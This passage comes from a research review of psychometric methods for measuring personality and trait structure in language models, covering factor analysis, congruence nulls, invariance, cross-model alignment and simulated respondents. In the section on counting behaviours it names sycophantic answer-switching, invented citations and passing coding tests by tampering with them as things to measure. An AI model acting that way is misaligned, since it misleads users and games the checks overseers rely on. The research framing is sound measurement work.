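3. Compute the eigenvalues again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues. Compare the second with the second-largest shuffled ones, and stop at the first failure.

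Comparing eigenvalues with those from shuffled data matters most when there are few cases, as when each row is a model. For n cases and p unrelated traits, random matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue near (1 + √(p/n))² when both numbers are large. With 240 items and 25 models, that is about 17, so an eigenvalue of 10 would be unremarkable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied parallel analysis to models' scores on six ability benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, which passes the old rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 but falls below the threshold of 1.92 from shuffled data. The method could not be used for one period that had only four models and four benchmarks.

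Parallel analysis can also miss real factors. It shuffles the columns to estimate noise, but the variance from a very large factor stays in the table and raises the threshold for the other factors. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing. For example, a study of 100 traits measured on 25 fine-tunes might find a first eigenvalue of 70 and a second of 3. Noise alone can produce an eigenvalue of about (1 + √4)² = 9, so the second factor fails. Subtracting the first factor leaves 30% of the variance and lowers the noise threshold to about 2.7, so the second factor passes. Dobriban and Owen recommend this kind of subtraction, with a stricter threshold to avoid accepting too many factors. Persona studies need it if a general dimension such as the Assistant Axis dominates the data, because they could otherwise miss smaller traits.

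Once the number of factors is fixed, their axes are still free. For any rotation R, Λf equals (ΛR)(Rᵀf), so the rotated loadings fit the data just as well. In the example above, the first two components have these loadings before and after a turn of 45 degrees:

| Trait | PC1 | PC2 | Rotated 1 | Rotated 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Warm | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
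| Careful | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Orderly | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

From the same table, one researcher could report a general factor plus a contrast, and another could report warmth and diligence. Psychologists usually prefer the rotated version, in which each trait loads on one factor, because it is easier to interpret. They may also let the axes tilt towards each other so that the factors can correlate. Fischer and Karl point out that two groups with the same structure can have very different loadings before rotation.

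### Tucker's congruence and its null

After rotating two solutions towards each other, researchers usually compare factors with Tucker's congruence coefficient. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, give the formula for two lists of loadings, x and y:

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

Researchers commonly treat 0.85 as fair similarity and 0.95 as equality. These cut-offs come mainly from experience and from comparisons with experts' judgements. Lovik and colleagues find real agreement only that values below 0.80 indicate a mismatch.

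The formula is a cosine and, unlike a Pearson correlation, does not subtract the mean of each list. It therefore tends to give a high value when all the loadings have the same sign, even if their relative sizes differ. Suppose four traits have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one model and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in another. The trait most strongly tied to the factor in the first model is the most weakly tied to it in the second. The Pearson correlation is −1, but φ = 1.64/1.74 = 0.94, at the top of the "fair" range.

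No other ordering of those four numbers gives a lower φ. The average over all 24 orderings is 0.97, so with these loadings a researcher who matched the traits at random would usually find two "equal" factors. A permutation null exposes the problem. The researcher shuffles the trait labels of one list, recomputes φ, and repeats this many times. If k of K shuffled values are at least as high as the observed one, then

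p = (k + 1)/(K + 1)

An observed φ of 0.94 would fall at the very bottom of this null distribution. If the analysis also rotates the factors or searches for the best match between them, each shuffled run has to repeat those steps, because they also raise φ. In *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, Korth and Tucker used simulations to estimate how high φ goes by chance, but many later studies still rely on fixed cut-offs. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) applied a permutation null to 37 models imitating survey respondents, and on one questionnaire 10 of them did no better than chance.

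Comparing two groups of people shows how high φ could reasonably go. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) split a human sample into random halves and compared their factors, which gave an average φ of 0.988 on one questionnaire and 0.984 on another. A model with a φ of 0.90 therefore matches the human factors clearly less well than a second sample of people would.

Loadings in persona research are likely to share the same sign, because researchers can score every trait so that the desirable end is positive. A general good-to-bad factor will then have a high φ between almost any two models, so finding it in both is weak evidence of a stable trait structure. Later factors, which contrast some traits with others, are less likely to match by chance. Even for these factors, it is best to report an ordinary correlation alongside φ. When Fischer and Karl compared New Zealand and Brazilian answers to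 one questionnaire, the two factors had φ values of 0.97 and 0.98, but the two countries' loadings correlated at only 0.81 and 0.89.

### Measurement invariance

Two groups can share a factor and still not be comparable on it. Suppose that one language has a stronger word for "angry" than another. Equally irritable people will then give different answers to the translated question. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write this as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the answers, w is the trait and v is the group. In factor analysis, each group g gets its own intercepts τ and loadings Λ:

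x = τ_g + Λ_g f + ε

Psychologists then test three levels in turn, each stricter than the last. The levels apply to questionnaires, but each has a rough counterpart for activations:

| Level | Requirement | What it allows | Counterpart in activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | The same items load on the same factors in each group, in the same direction | Saying that the groups share a structure | The same traits group together in both models |
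| Metric | Λ₁ = Λ₂ | Comparing correlations and the size of changes | One unit along a direction changes behaviour equally in both models |
| Scalar | Λ₁ = Λ₂ and τ₁ = τ₂ | Comparing average levels | The same position on a direction means the same behaviour in both models |

For a persona vector, let p be an answer's projection onto the vector and y a rating of how strongly the answer shows the trait. In each model, a researcher can fit

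y = a_g + b_g p + error

Metric invariance corresponds to equal slopes b across models, and scalar invariance to equal slopes and equal intercepts a. Suppose y = 10 + 5p in one model and y = 30 + 5p in another, where p is the projection and y is the sycophancy rating. Increasing p by one unit adds five points in both models, but a projection of 4 means a rating of 30 in the first and 50 in the second, so a developer could not use the same alarm threshold for both. The slopes also depend on the units of p, because activations can be several times longer in one model or layer than in another. Before comparing slopes, researchers would have to agree on a common unit, such as the standard deviation of the projection over a shared set of prompts.

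*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested the first two levels on models imitating particular people. The researchers compared the models with people, with one another, and with themselves under different prompts. They checked whether the same questionnaire items clustered together in each group, then used a permutation test to see whether the loadings differed.

Tests of factor-model fit and invariance are worth running on language models, even though human groups from different cultures often fail them. Fischer and Karl conclude from the human failures that researchers should not compare groups' scores where the structures differ. Invariance also often fails when models answer human questionnaires, so a statement that one model is more agreeable than the average person often has no clear meaning. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) instead cites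 the human failures to call the tests trivial and irrelevant as measures of a language model's ability. Those failures are a good reason not to treat one failed test as proof that a model has no personality.

### Comparing models whose coordinates differ

Cosines between directions from separately trained models are meaningless because each model has its own coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows how arbitrary these coordinates are. If you multiply every activation h at one layer by an invertible matrix M and undo the multiplication at the start of the next layer, the model gives exactly the same outputs, but its directions at that layer have different coordinates. Unless M only rotates and rescales the space evenly, the angles between those directions change too, so even cosines within one model depend partly on which of many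 equivalent sets of weights it has.

The simplest remedy is to compare relations between traits, by computing the cosine between every pair of traits in each model and correlating the two lists of cosines. With 16 traits there are 120 pairs, but they aren't independent, because each trait appears in 15 of them. The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the trait names in one model, so that the rows and columns of that model's cosine table move together, and recomputing the correlation after each shuffle. Hsu and colleagues used the test to compare the cosines of 16 directions with the correlations between the same 16 questionnaire scales in their students. The Mantel correlation was 0.66 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model and 0.13 in its base version, which had not gone through chat training. They caution that their directions were not very reliable in the smaller models,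 so values near zero there could reflect noise.

Other similarity measures need more care when there are few traits. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two similarity tables and normally runs from 0 to 1. If a researcher draws 16 random vectors in each of two models with thousands of dimensions, the vectors in each model will be almost at right angles to one another. Both tables then have ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so ordinary CKA comes out close to 1 even though the vectors are random. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find that this bias grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. A measure that counts shared nearest neighbours has a chance level of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of items. With 16 traits and three neighbours for each, two unrelated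 models would share 20% of neighbours on average.

Searching for the best pair of layers adds to the problem, because two models with 30 layers each offer 900 pairs, and the highest of 900 scores can look impressive by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the items, repeat the whole search, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. After this correction, much of the reported convergence between vision and language models disappeared on global measures such as CKA, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. A later study, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), instead subtracted the average shuffled value and found that CKA still rose with model size at the last layer of one model family, though not clearly in the middle layers. Whether models seem to converge can therefore depend on the choice of correction.

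Researchers can also align the two spaces. Put the trait vectors of one model in the rows of X and those of the other in the rows of Y, with the traits in the same order. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation R that makes XR as close as possible to Y. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a set of stretches, gives the answer:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

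Here Σ holds the stretches. Dropping them leaves a pure rotation, possibly with a reflection, which keeps every angle between traits.

Rotations carry word representations between language models surprisingly well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately on different languages. Raw coordinates matched 0.2% of test items correctly, and one rotation raised this to 88.7%. Murphy and Brostow studied the directions that make a model more likely to produce particular words. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words between models. The rotated directions steered the receiving model 92% as well as those from the best unrestricted linear map. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering a model with directions rotated from another model scored 5.6 points lower on the paper's measure of faithfulness than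 steering with the model's own directions.

These results do not automatically apply to personas, because researchers have far fewer traits than words to work with. If 16 trait vectors are at right angles to one another in both models, a rotation can line up the two sets perfectly in any order, matching "evil" to "humorous" as easily as to "evil". A close fit on the traits used to find the rotation is therefore no evidence of a shared structure. A better test would fit the rotation on thousands of ordinary words or passages, then check whether it maps each trait vector to the one for the same trait in the other model, and whether the rotated vectors still steer behaviour.

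Murphy and Brostow's comparison of similarity tables needs a baseline too. Late in the network, their word directions had an average CKA of 0.78 between model families, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. This version of CKA corrects for the bias described above. But the output vectors that models store for each word, which don't depend on the layers' processing, already had a CKA of 0.64. Most of the agreement was therefore present in the models' vocabularies. A persona study would likewise need to measure how much of the agreement comes from the similarity of the trait words.

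Fine-tunes of one model start from the same weights, so their activations share a coordinate system and researchers can compare directions by cosine, as Li and colleagues did for misalignment. LoRA adapter weights are harder to compare this way because each adapter starts from random numbers. *Weight-space geometry*, a set of notes on 134 adapters trained on single traits, reports a cosine of only 0.018 between adapters trained on the same trait from different random starts. The arrangement of the traits relative to one another was still nearly the same, which a researcher who looked only at the cosine between matching adapters would have missed.

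### Random, shuffled and matched nulls

The cosine between two persona directions should be compared with a baseline. The usual baseline is the cosine between two random directions, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. By this test, almost any two directions computed from real text will have a cosine significantly different from 0.

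Real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. If most of their variation lies in about 50 directions, the cosine between two random differences between activations will have a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14, so a value of 0.3 is only about two standard deviations from zero. Activations may also share a large common component. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) used a language model trained to represent sentence meaning to convert each of the 50 items in a Big Five questionnaire into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Items about different traits had an average cosine of 0.57. Compared with random directions, all of these pairs would count as strongly related.

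A shuffled-label null keeps the real activations. The researcher takes the answers that produced a persona vector, randomly reassigns them to the "expressed" and "suppressed" groups, and again subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's. Repeating this many times shows which cosines arise from a random split of the same answers. The test does not control for confounds such as length, because shuffling removes the difference in length between the groups along with the difference in character.

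Matched controls test whether trait vectors are similar only because the answers used to compute them share a length, topic or style. To check whether "evil" and "rude" vectors are similar only because both kinds of answer are short, a researcher can compute a vector from short and long answers with the same character, remove that direction from both trait vectors, and recompute their cosine. Asking different questions for each trait guards against shared topics, and writing every answer in the same format guards against shared style. Shared style may explain why Li and colleagues found similar misalignment directions for unrelated subjects. A cosine that stays high after such controls is stronger evidence that the traits are related than one that is 20 standard deviations above a random direction.

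An analysis can give a result far from zero even when the data are shuffled. Hsu and colleagues trained a regression to predict questionnaire answers from a model's activations, and compared the correlations among the predicted scores with those among the students' real scores. A slope of 1 would mean the two sets of correlations were equally strong. In Llama 3 8B Instruct the slope was 1.70, which suggests that the model exaggerates how closely human traits are related. Shuffling the activations reduced the slope to 0.25. In a version of the analysis that predicted scores for whole scales, the slope was 1.96, and shuffling the students' scores reduced it only to an average of 0.70.

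They also ran the method on artificial data with exactly the human correlations. With little noise it returned a slope near 1, the correct value, but with a lot of noise the slope rose to about 1.5. The method could therefore have produced much of the exaggeration by itself, although the shuffled runs show that the activations contain real information about the students. Studies of persona structure seldom test their methods on data for which the right answer is known beforehand.

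### The circularity of human trait words

Human vocabulary can influence a study of persona structure through the list of traits, the prompts and the judge. The list alone can determine which dimension comes first. Suppose it contains ten near-synonyms of "kind" and two words for curiosity, and words within each group correlate at 0.6. The kindness component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 and the curiosity component 1.6, so kindness looks four times as important because the list has more words for it.

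The prompts add a second link. If a description of "kind" mentions warmth and a description of "warm" mentions kindness, the two persona vectors will both include those words' effects on the model's activations. The judge model adds a third link because its overall evaluation of an answer may inflate its ratings of both kindness and honesty, as happens with human raters. If this overall evaluation accounts for 30% of the variance in each rating, two traits that are unrelated in the answers themselves will correlate at 0.3. The recipe for persona vectors also uses the judge's ratings to decide which answers to keep, so how the judge interprets a trait affects the vector itself.

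Yanitski and Westbury show how much structure wording can produce without any respondents. They factor-analysed the similarities between their 50 items and compared the resulting factors with those from the answers of 874,434 people. The φ between each wording-based factor and its closest human factor ranged from 0.52 for agreeableness to 0.92 for openness. Wording can also produce a general factor. In a study they cite of 145 psychiatric symptom items, the general factor in the wording had a φ of 0.97 with the general factor in people's answers, but the narrower factors diverged.

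One response is to measure the similarity of the wording and subtract its influence. When Hsu and colleagues did this for their 16 scales, the average match between the models' directions and the human correlations fell only from 0.115 to 0.113, and no model's match fell by more than 0.03. This is evidence that the geometry does not simply copy the similarity of the texts. But such a control can remove only what the similarity measure picks up. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, items for opposite ends of one trait, which people answer in opposite ways, had an average cosine of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for items about different traits. Subtracting similarity may therefore not remove a model's knowledge that "talkative" and "quiet" are opposites, which it can also learn from language alone. The way persona vectors are made can also build in this opposition. If the vector for "talkative"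 is the mean of talkative answers minus the mean of quiet ones, the vector for "quiet" made from the same answers will be its exact negative.

The most informative cases are those where behaviours group differently from the words used to describe them. In the psychiatric study, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers even though the items described them in different terms, probably because the symptoms occur together in the body. A comparable finding for language models would be two behaviours that nobody describes in similar terms but that rise and fall together across many fine-tunes.

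Researchers can test for trait structure by counting behaviours instead of asking a judge to rate traits. They could record how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how many of the sources it cites don't exist, or how often it passes a coding test by tampering with the test. Correlations between these counts don't depend on how a judge interprets "sycophantic" or "dishonest". But researchers still have to choose which behaviours to count, and a list with ten kinds of cheating and two kinds of flattery would overrepresent cheating, just as a list of adjectives overrepresents kindness.

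## Trait words and simulated survey respondents

Counting behaviours takes a lot of work, and many studies of trait structure in language models instead examine how a model represents trait adjectives, or have it fill in questionnaires as if it were hundreds of different people. Such studies measure what a model has learned about people rather than the model's own character. To predict text well, a model has to learn that generous characters are seldom cruel, regardless of how the model itself behaves. An assistant whose own character never varied could still reproduce the Big Five while imitating 300 different people.

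### Factors from word meanings

In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) repeated the classic adjective studies with a language model instead of respondents. They used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained to fill in missing words, and 435 adjectives for which they already had 899 sets of self- and peer-ratings. For each adjective, they wrote a sentence in which friends describe the speaker's personality with that adjective and a second word, which was left blank. The model's vector for the blank, a list of 1,024 numbers, represented the adjective. Adjectives that pair well with the same words get similar vectors, so Cutler and Condon could correlate the vectors as psychologists correlate ratings.

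The first three components resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Their congruence with the components in the human ratings was 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, so by the usual cut-off of 0.85 only the first counts as fairly similar. None of the 18 models tested had a separate component for neuroticism or intellect. This three-part structure is close to the three factors that De Raad and colleagues found across human languages. One of the 18 models, a classifier for toxic comments, had only one component, so the number of dimensions can depend on what a model was trained to do.

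Correlations between adjectives were about three times as large in DeBERTa as in the human ratings, but 75% of them had the same sign. Cutler and Condon conclude that large samples of ratings have mostly the meaning of the words in common. If so, a language model matches human ratings partly because both reflect the meanings of the same words.

That vocabulary also contains a general factor. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) applied language models to three classic sets of trait words and found a factor running from undesirable to desirable traits. This factor correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in the original data. The words alone are therefore reason to expect a good-to-bad dimension among persona vectors.

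Some methods fail to recover human trait factors from word meanings. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, sorted 2,818 trait adjectives into six clusters using a model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to pieces of text. The clusters did not resemble the Big Five. The tightest cluster included "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", which are all unfavorable and all have a negative prefix. When they clustered 300 questionnaire items, four of the Big Five appeared but extraversion did not. Yanitski and Westbury saw a similar effect of grammar, in which one of their factors grouped negatively phrased items from four different traits. Cutler and Condon may have avoided this problem by using sentences that made the model treat each adjective as a description of someone, but they also used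 components rather than clusters, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Log-probabilities of Goldberg's 100 adjectives

For *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) used 208 personal stories that GPT-4 had written in character. Each character was high or low on each of the Big Five, which gives 32 combinations, and GPT-4 was instructed not to mention the traits. The researchers showed each story to another model, such as Llama-3.1-70B, with a prompt asking for one adjective to describe its author. They recorded the log-probability of each of Goldberg's 100 adjectives instead of letting the model answer, summing over tokens when an adjective had more than one.

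The result is a table X with 208 rows and 100 columns. Common words have higher log-probabilities whatever the story. "Introverted" averaged −5.7 and "unenvious" −20.0, so Suh and colleagues subtracted each column's mean. They then applied a singular value decomposition:

X = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V lists the adjectives' loadings on one dimension, and the matching column of U gives the stories' positions on it. The squares of the values in Σ show how much variance each dimension accounts for. The first five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the amount per dimension dropped markedly after the fifth. To name each dimension, the researchers used the sign of a story's position on it to predict GPT-4's five labels, and checked which label it predicted best. Guessing would be right about half the time.

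| Dimension | Label it predicts best | Accuracy | Strongest adjectives at one end | Strongest adjectives at the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Extraversion | 90% | Careless, energetic | Introspective, quiet |
| 2 | Openness | 80% | Anxious, introverted | Daring, energetic |
| 3 | Agreeableness | 82% | Kind, helpful | Rude, distrustful |
| 4 | Neuroticism | 73% | Nervous, anxious | Rude, unsympathetic |
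| 5 | Conscientiousness | 80% | Haphazard, shy | Assertive, efficient |

Suh and colleagues call this a one-to-one correspondence with the Big Five. The labels match, but the adjectives that load on each dimension are more mixed. The "openness" dimension mostly contrasts anxious, withdrawn people with bold ones, and "intellectual" has a loading of only 0.01 on it. "Careless" has the largest loading on the "extraversion" dimension. Rotating the axes might separate the traits better.

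Goldberg's adjectives favour a five-factor result by design, and so do the stories, because GPT-4's instructions varied the same five traits. A model that interpreted the stories correctly would therefore probably produce about five strong dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that one model can identify the traits another wrote into a story, but weak evidence that models would produce five dimensions if the characters varied freely.

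The gains in predicting personality need a similar qualification, because the largest came from a regression trained on labelled stories. That regression used the 100 log-probabilities and identified the labels with an average accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 86.7% for a smaller model fine-tuned on the task and 69.8% for GPT-4 rating the authors directly. Without labels, the five dimensions alone reached 79.1% with the same model, which is better than GPT-4's direct ratings but worse than the fine-tuned model.

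### A HEXACO study with simulated people

Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, built their population from occupations instead of trait labels. They repeated a 2004 study by Ashton, Lee and Goldberg, in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives, but replaced the people with 310 "agents", each of them GPT-4 prompted with a short biography. GPT-4 also wrote the biographies, which gave an age, an occupation, hobbies, two good qualities and one flaw. The occupations roughly followed the census for England and Wales.

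When the researchers extracted six factors, three were coherent and close to HEXACO: dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness, the low ends of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness. Emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only when they extracted a seventh factor. They preferred a ten-factor solution, which split emotionality into separate factors for lack of sentimentality, lack of anxiety and gendered words such as "womanly". Openness also split, with scholarly and artistic interests on different factors.

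The plot of eigenvalues had pointed to five factors. The preference for ten rests on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a scale go together, and some of the alphas look wrong. In the five-factor solution, for example, "forceful" and "placid" loaded strongly on opposite ends of one factor, yet its alpha was −0.56. One would expect a negative value if nobody had reversed the scores for the "placid" end before computing alpha. Factors with words at both ends would then look unreliable, and the comparison would favour solutions with one-sided factors.

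Mercer and colleagues then gave the same agents a standard 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Ignoring signs, the agents' scores on the adjective factors correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.93 for conscientiousness and above 0.8 for honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, but at only 0.45 for openness. When other models answered the questionnaire with the same biographies, their scores also correlated with GPT-4's adjective ratings. The average correlation across the six traits was 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.72 for Microsoft's Phi-4, close to GPT-4's own 0.76, but 0.22 for the much smaller Llama 3.2. The larger models evidently infer similar traits from a biography. They could agree about these invented people even if their own assistant personas had little in common.

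The factors were less stable when the population changed. In a second set of biographies, many of the agents were architects, entrepreneurs or graphic designers, and their flaws were mild, such as poor time management. Introversion, lack of conscientiousness and lack of scholarly interests appeared again, but one factor mixed agreeableness with emotionality, and honesty-humility disappeared. Factor analysis can only find traits on which the agents differ. Mercer and colleagues attribute the loss of honesty-humility to the biographies, because the first set had included some dishonest people, such as a pet carer with a manipulative side.

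Safety training probably removed some of the variation too. All the agents in the first population gave the same answer for "sadistic" and "homicidal", and in the second population the same happened with 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "treacherous". The researchers had to drop these words, although they are among the most relevant to misaligned models. A study of self-ratings can therefore miss a malicious dimension that other prompts or fine-tuning would reveal.

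### Real profiles and a statistical baseline

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė simulated real people instead of using invented biographies. They used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. These items pose the same statistical problem as personality scales, though they are not personality scales themselves. The researchers gave 37 models profiles of 100 of the employees. Each profile contained 11 facts, such as age, education and managerial role, but none of the employee's survey answers. The researchers then compared the simulated answers with the real ones in several ways, including the spread of answers to each item and the correlations between items, and combined the results into a similarity score from 0 to 1.

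They ran the same test on a Gaussian copula, a statistical procedure that generates random answers while preserving each item's distribution and the correlations between items, without using the items' meaning. Fitted to the other 163 employees, it scored 0.82. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample. The copula had the advantage of being fitted to human answers to the same questionnaire, so a similar score is a respectable result for the model. Which of the two scores higher also depends on how the score weights its parts. A high score is not evidence that a model understands the individuals, because the copula scored about the same without any information about them.

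The simulated answers were too uniform. A typical simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across items, compared with 1.19 for real employees, because the models avoided the ends of the scale. The simulated answers were also too coherent. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales in the models' data failed a standard test of whether they measure different things, compared with 33% in the human data. On all four questionnaires, the general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variance in the models' data than in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model reduces a profile to one impression, such as "hardworking", and answers every related item to match.

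Factor congruence (φ) obscured much of this. The average φ between the models' factors and the human ones was 0.86 on the engagement questionnaire and 0.83 on the performance questionnaire, but the performance questionnaire gives stronger evidence of a shared structure. Shuffling the engagement items still gave an average of 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models fell within the range expected by chance. Shuffling the performance items gave only 0.37, and all 30 models with a usable factor solution did better than chance.

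The models resembled one another (average similarity 0.73) about as much as they resembled the employees (median 0.71). Averaging the answers of all 37 models produced a score of 0.56, lower than that of any individual model, because it removed differences between respondents while probably keeping the errors that the models share. Agreement across models is therefore a poor substitute for a comparison with people, and a factor that recurs in many models' simulations may be a shared stereotype.

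### From trait words to persona directions

Persona vectors draw on the same knowledge of people, since they usually come from role-play. Geng and colleagues extracted 385 trait directions from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, and the two largest components were intellectual competence (37% of the variance) and interpersonal warmth (22%). In 1968, psychologists found the same two dimensions in people's judgements of trait words. The correlation with human impressions was 0.77 and fell only to 0.71 when the researchers removed comparisons between near-equivalent traits, so synonyms do not explain the match. The activations therefore represent in fairly fine detail how people think traits go together, and this structure has more than one large dimension.

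Such a map could matter for fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues propose that training makes a model infer what kind of character it is playing. If so, the associations between traits in human writing are a natural basis for that inference and would predict which traits change together. Recovering human factors from text makes this prediction possible but does not test it.

The map also seems to cover how characters present themselves more than what they do. Geng and colleagues compared the trait directions with quoted dialogue from 256 characters that they had not used to build the directions. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings. Little John was one of the failures. His blunt lines made him look cold and self-interested, but human raters see him as a warm companion. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found a similar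 gap when models played people from particular demographic groups. The models' questionnaire answers shifted as expected for those groups, but the probabilities they assigned to generated text did not follow the human patterns.

The excess coherence of simulated respondents can bias estimates of the number of trait dimensions. If a model reduces each character to a single overall impression, persona vectors from role-play will be too strongly correlated, and their first component will account for too much of the variance. Traits that look inseparable in such data could still change independently when training changes the assistant itself.

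## Questionnaires answered by many models

A researcher can also give a questionnaire to chat models without assigning them characters. Each model's default assistant then counts as one respondent, and the correlations between traits describe differences between models. This is the closest parallel to an ordinary personality study of people. However, the answers are only self-descriptions, which may have little to do with how the model behaves with users.

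### Reliable scores without the human factors

Some researchers have found that models' scores pass many of the usual checks. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, along with 11 tests of related characteristics. They called a model's scores valid only if scores on the two questionnaires correlated for the same trait, correlated much less for different traits, and related to the other tests as people's scores do. Some models met these standards under particular prompts, and larger models with chat-style training did better.

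However, the respondents in these statistics were individual runs of the models, not the 18 models themselves. To create variation, Serapio-García and colleagues ran the questionnaires on each model 1,250 times, changing the wording and adding one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as a liking for remodelling homes. Their results therefore show that a model can keep a consistent profile across two questionnaires when the prompt stays the same, but not which traits distinguish one model from another. Whether the items formed five factors was only a side question in their study.

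Sühr and colleagues mainly asked whether language models' questionnaire answers have the same trait structure as people's. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the 60-item BFI-2, a recent Big Five questionnaire, as 100 different personas. In people, the items for each trait load on the same factor, and oppositely worded items load with opposite signs. None of the three language models reproduced this pattern. They also tested the five-factor model with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 when the five-factor model reproduces the correlations between items perfectly and should be at least 0.95. GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best and Llama 2 only 0.32. People reached just 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, so the standard is hard to meet, but the language models did clearly worse.

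Despite this, Cronbach's alpha in one prompt setting was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, higher than the 0.87 for people. Alpha rises when the items in a scale correlate for any reason, so it can be high even when the factors are wrong. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Serapio-García and colleagues, who relied on alpha and similar measures. Sühr and colleagues add that the earlier team's 300-item questionnaire or its PaLM models might also have produced better data.

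One reason for the odd factors is that models tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content, so the same model can agree both that it is extraverted and that it is introverted. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency by reversing the scores of negatively worded items and subtracting their average from that of the positively worded ones. The difference averaged about zero in a sample of more than a million people. It was 0.6 points for GPT-4, which is high but within the human range, and 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

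Average scores hide such contradictions. A respondent that answers 4 ("agree") to everything gets 4 on the positively worded items and 2 on the reversed ones, so it averages 3 on every trait with equal numbers of each. Human averages on the BFI-2 range from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model with a "human-like" profile may have ignored the content of the questions.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a single item to show what goes wrong. The item describes someone who is inventive and finds clever ways to do things, and it should measure openness. Among people, its loading on openness is 0.60. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the item was almost as strongly tied to neuroticism (0.24). Squaring a loading gives the share of the item's variance that the factor explains:

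0.60² = 36% in people, 0.25² ≈ 6% in GPT-4

The human and GPT-4 figures are hard to compare directly because the human figure describes differences between people, while GPT-4's describes random variation between runs of one model. 18 of the 60 items had no variation across those runs. The GPT-4 result is good evidence that the human scoring key does not fit these data, but it does not show how the item would behave across many models. Juan Manuel Contreras notes in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that Peereboom and colleagues (2025) also failed to reproduce the human factor structure.

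Socially desirable answering could also distort the factors. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes how training a model to be agreeable can merge separate traits into one general factor while raising alpha.

### One large dimension across 45 questionnaires

If the human factors do not appear, something else must account for the differences between models. To look for it, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. The questionnaires covered personality, emotion regulation, thinking styles, values, relationships and well-being. Each request contained one item and asked for one number, and the main prompt did not specify who was answering.

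The first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 questionnaire scores, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Ignoring signs, the first component correlated at 0.95 with a questionnaire on empathy, 0.93 with the HEXACO and 0.91 with a test designed to detect socially desirable answering. Two models that seem to differ in empathy, mindfulness and personality may therefore differ mainly in one way of responding.

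PC1 explains too much variance to be due to chance. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, the largest eigenvalue would be near 3.8, or about 8% of the variance, according to the formula from random matrix theory. PC2 also exceeds this threshold. PC3 does not, but it exceeds the threshold of roughly 4.5% that applies once PC1 is removed. So even these heavily summarised data probably have more than one dimension.

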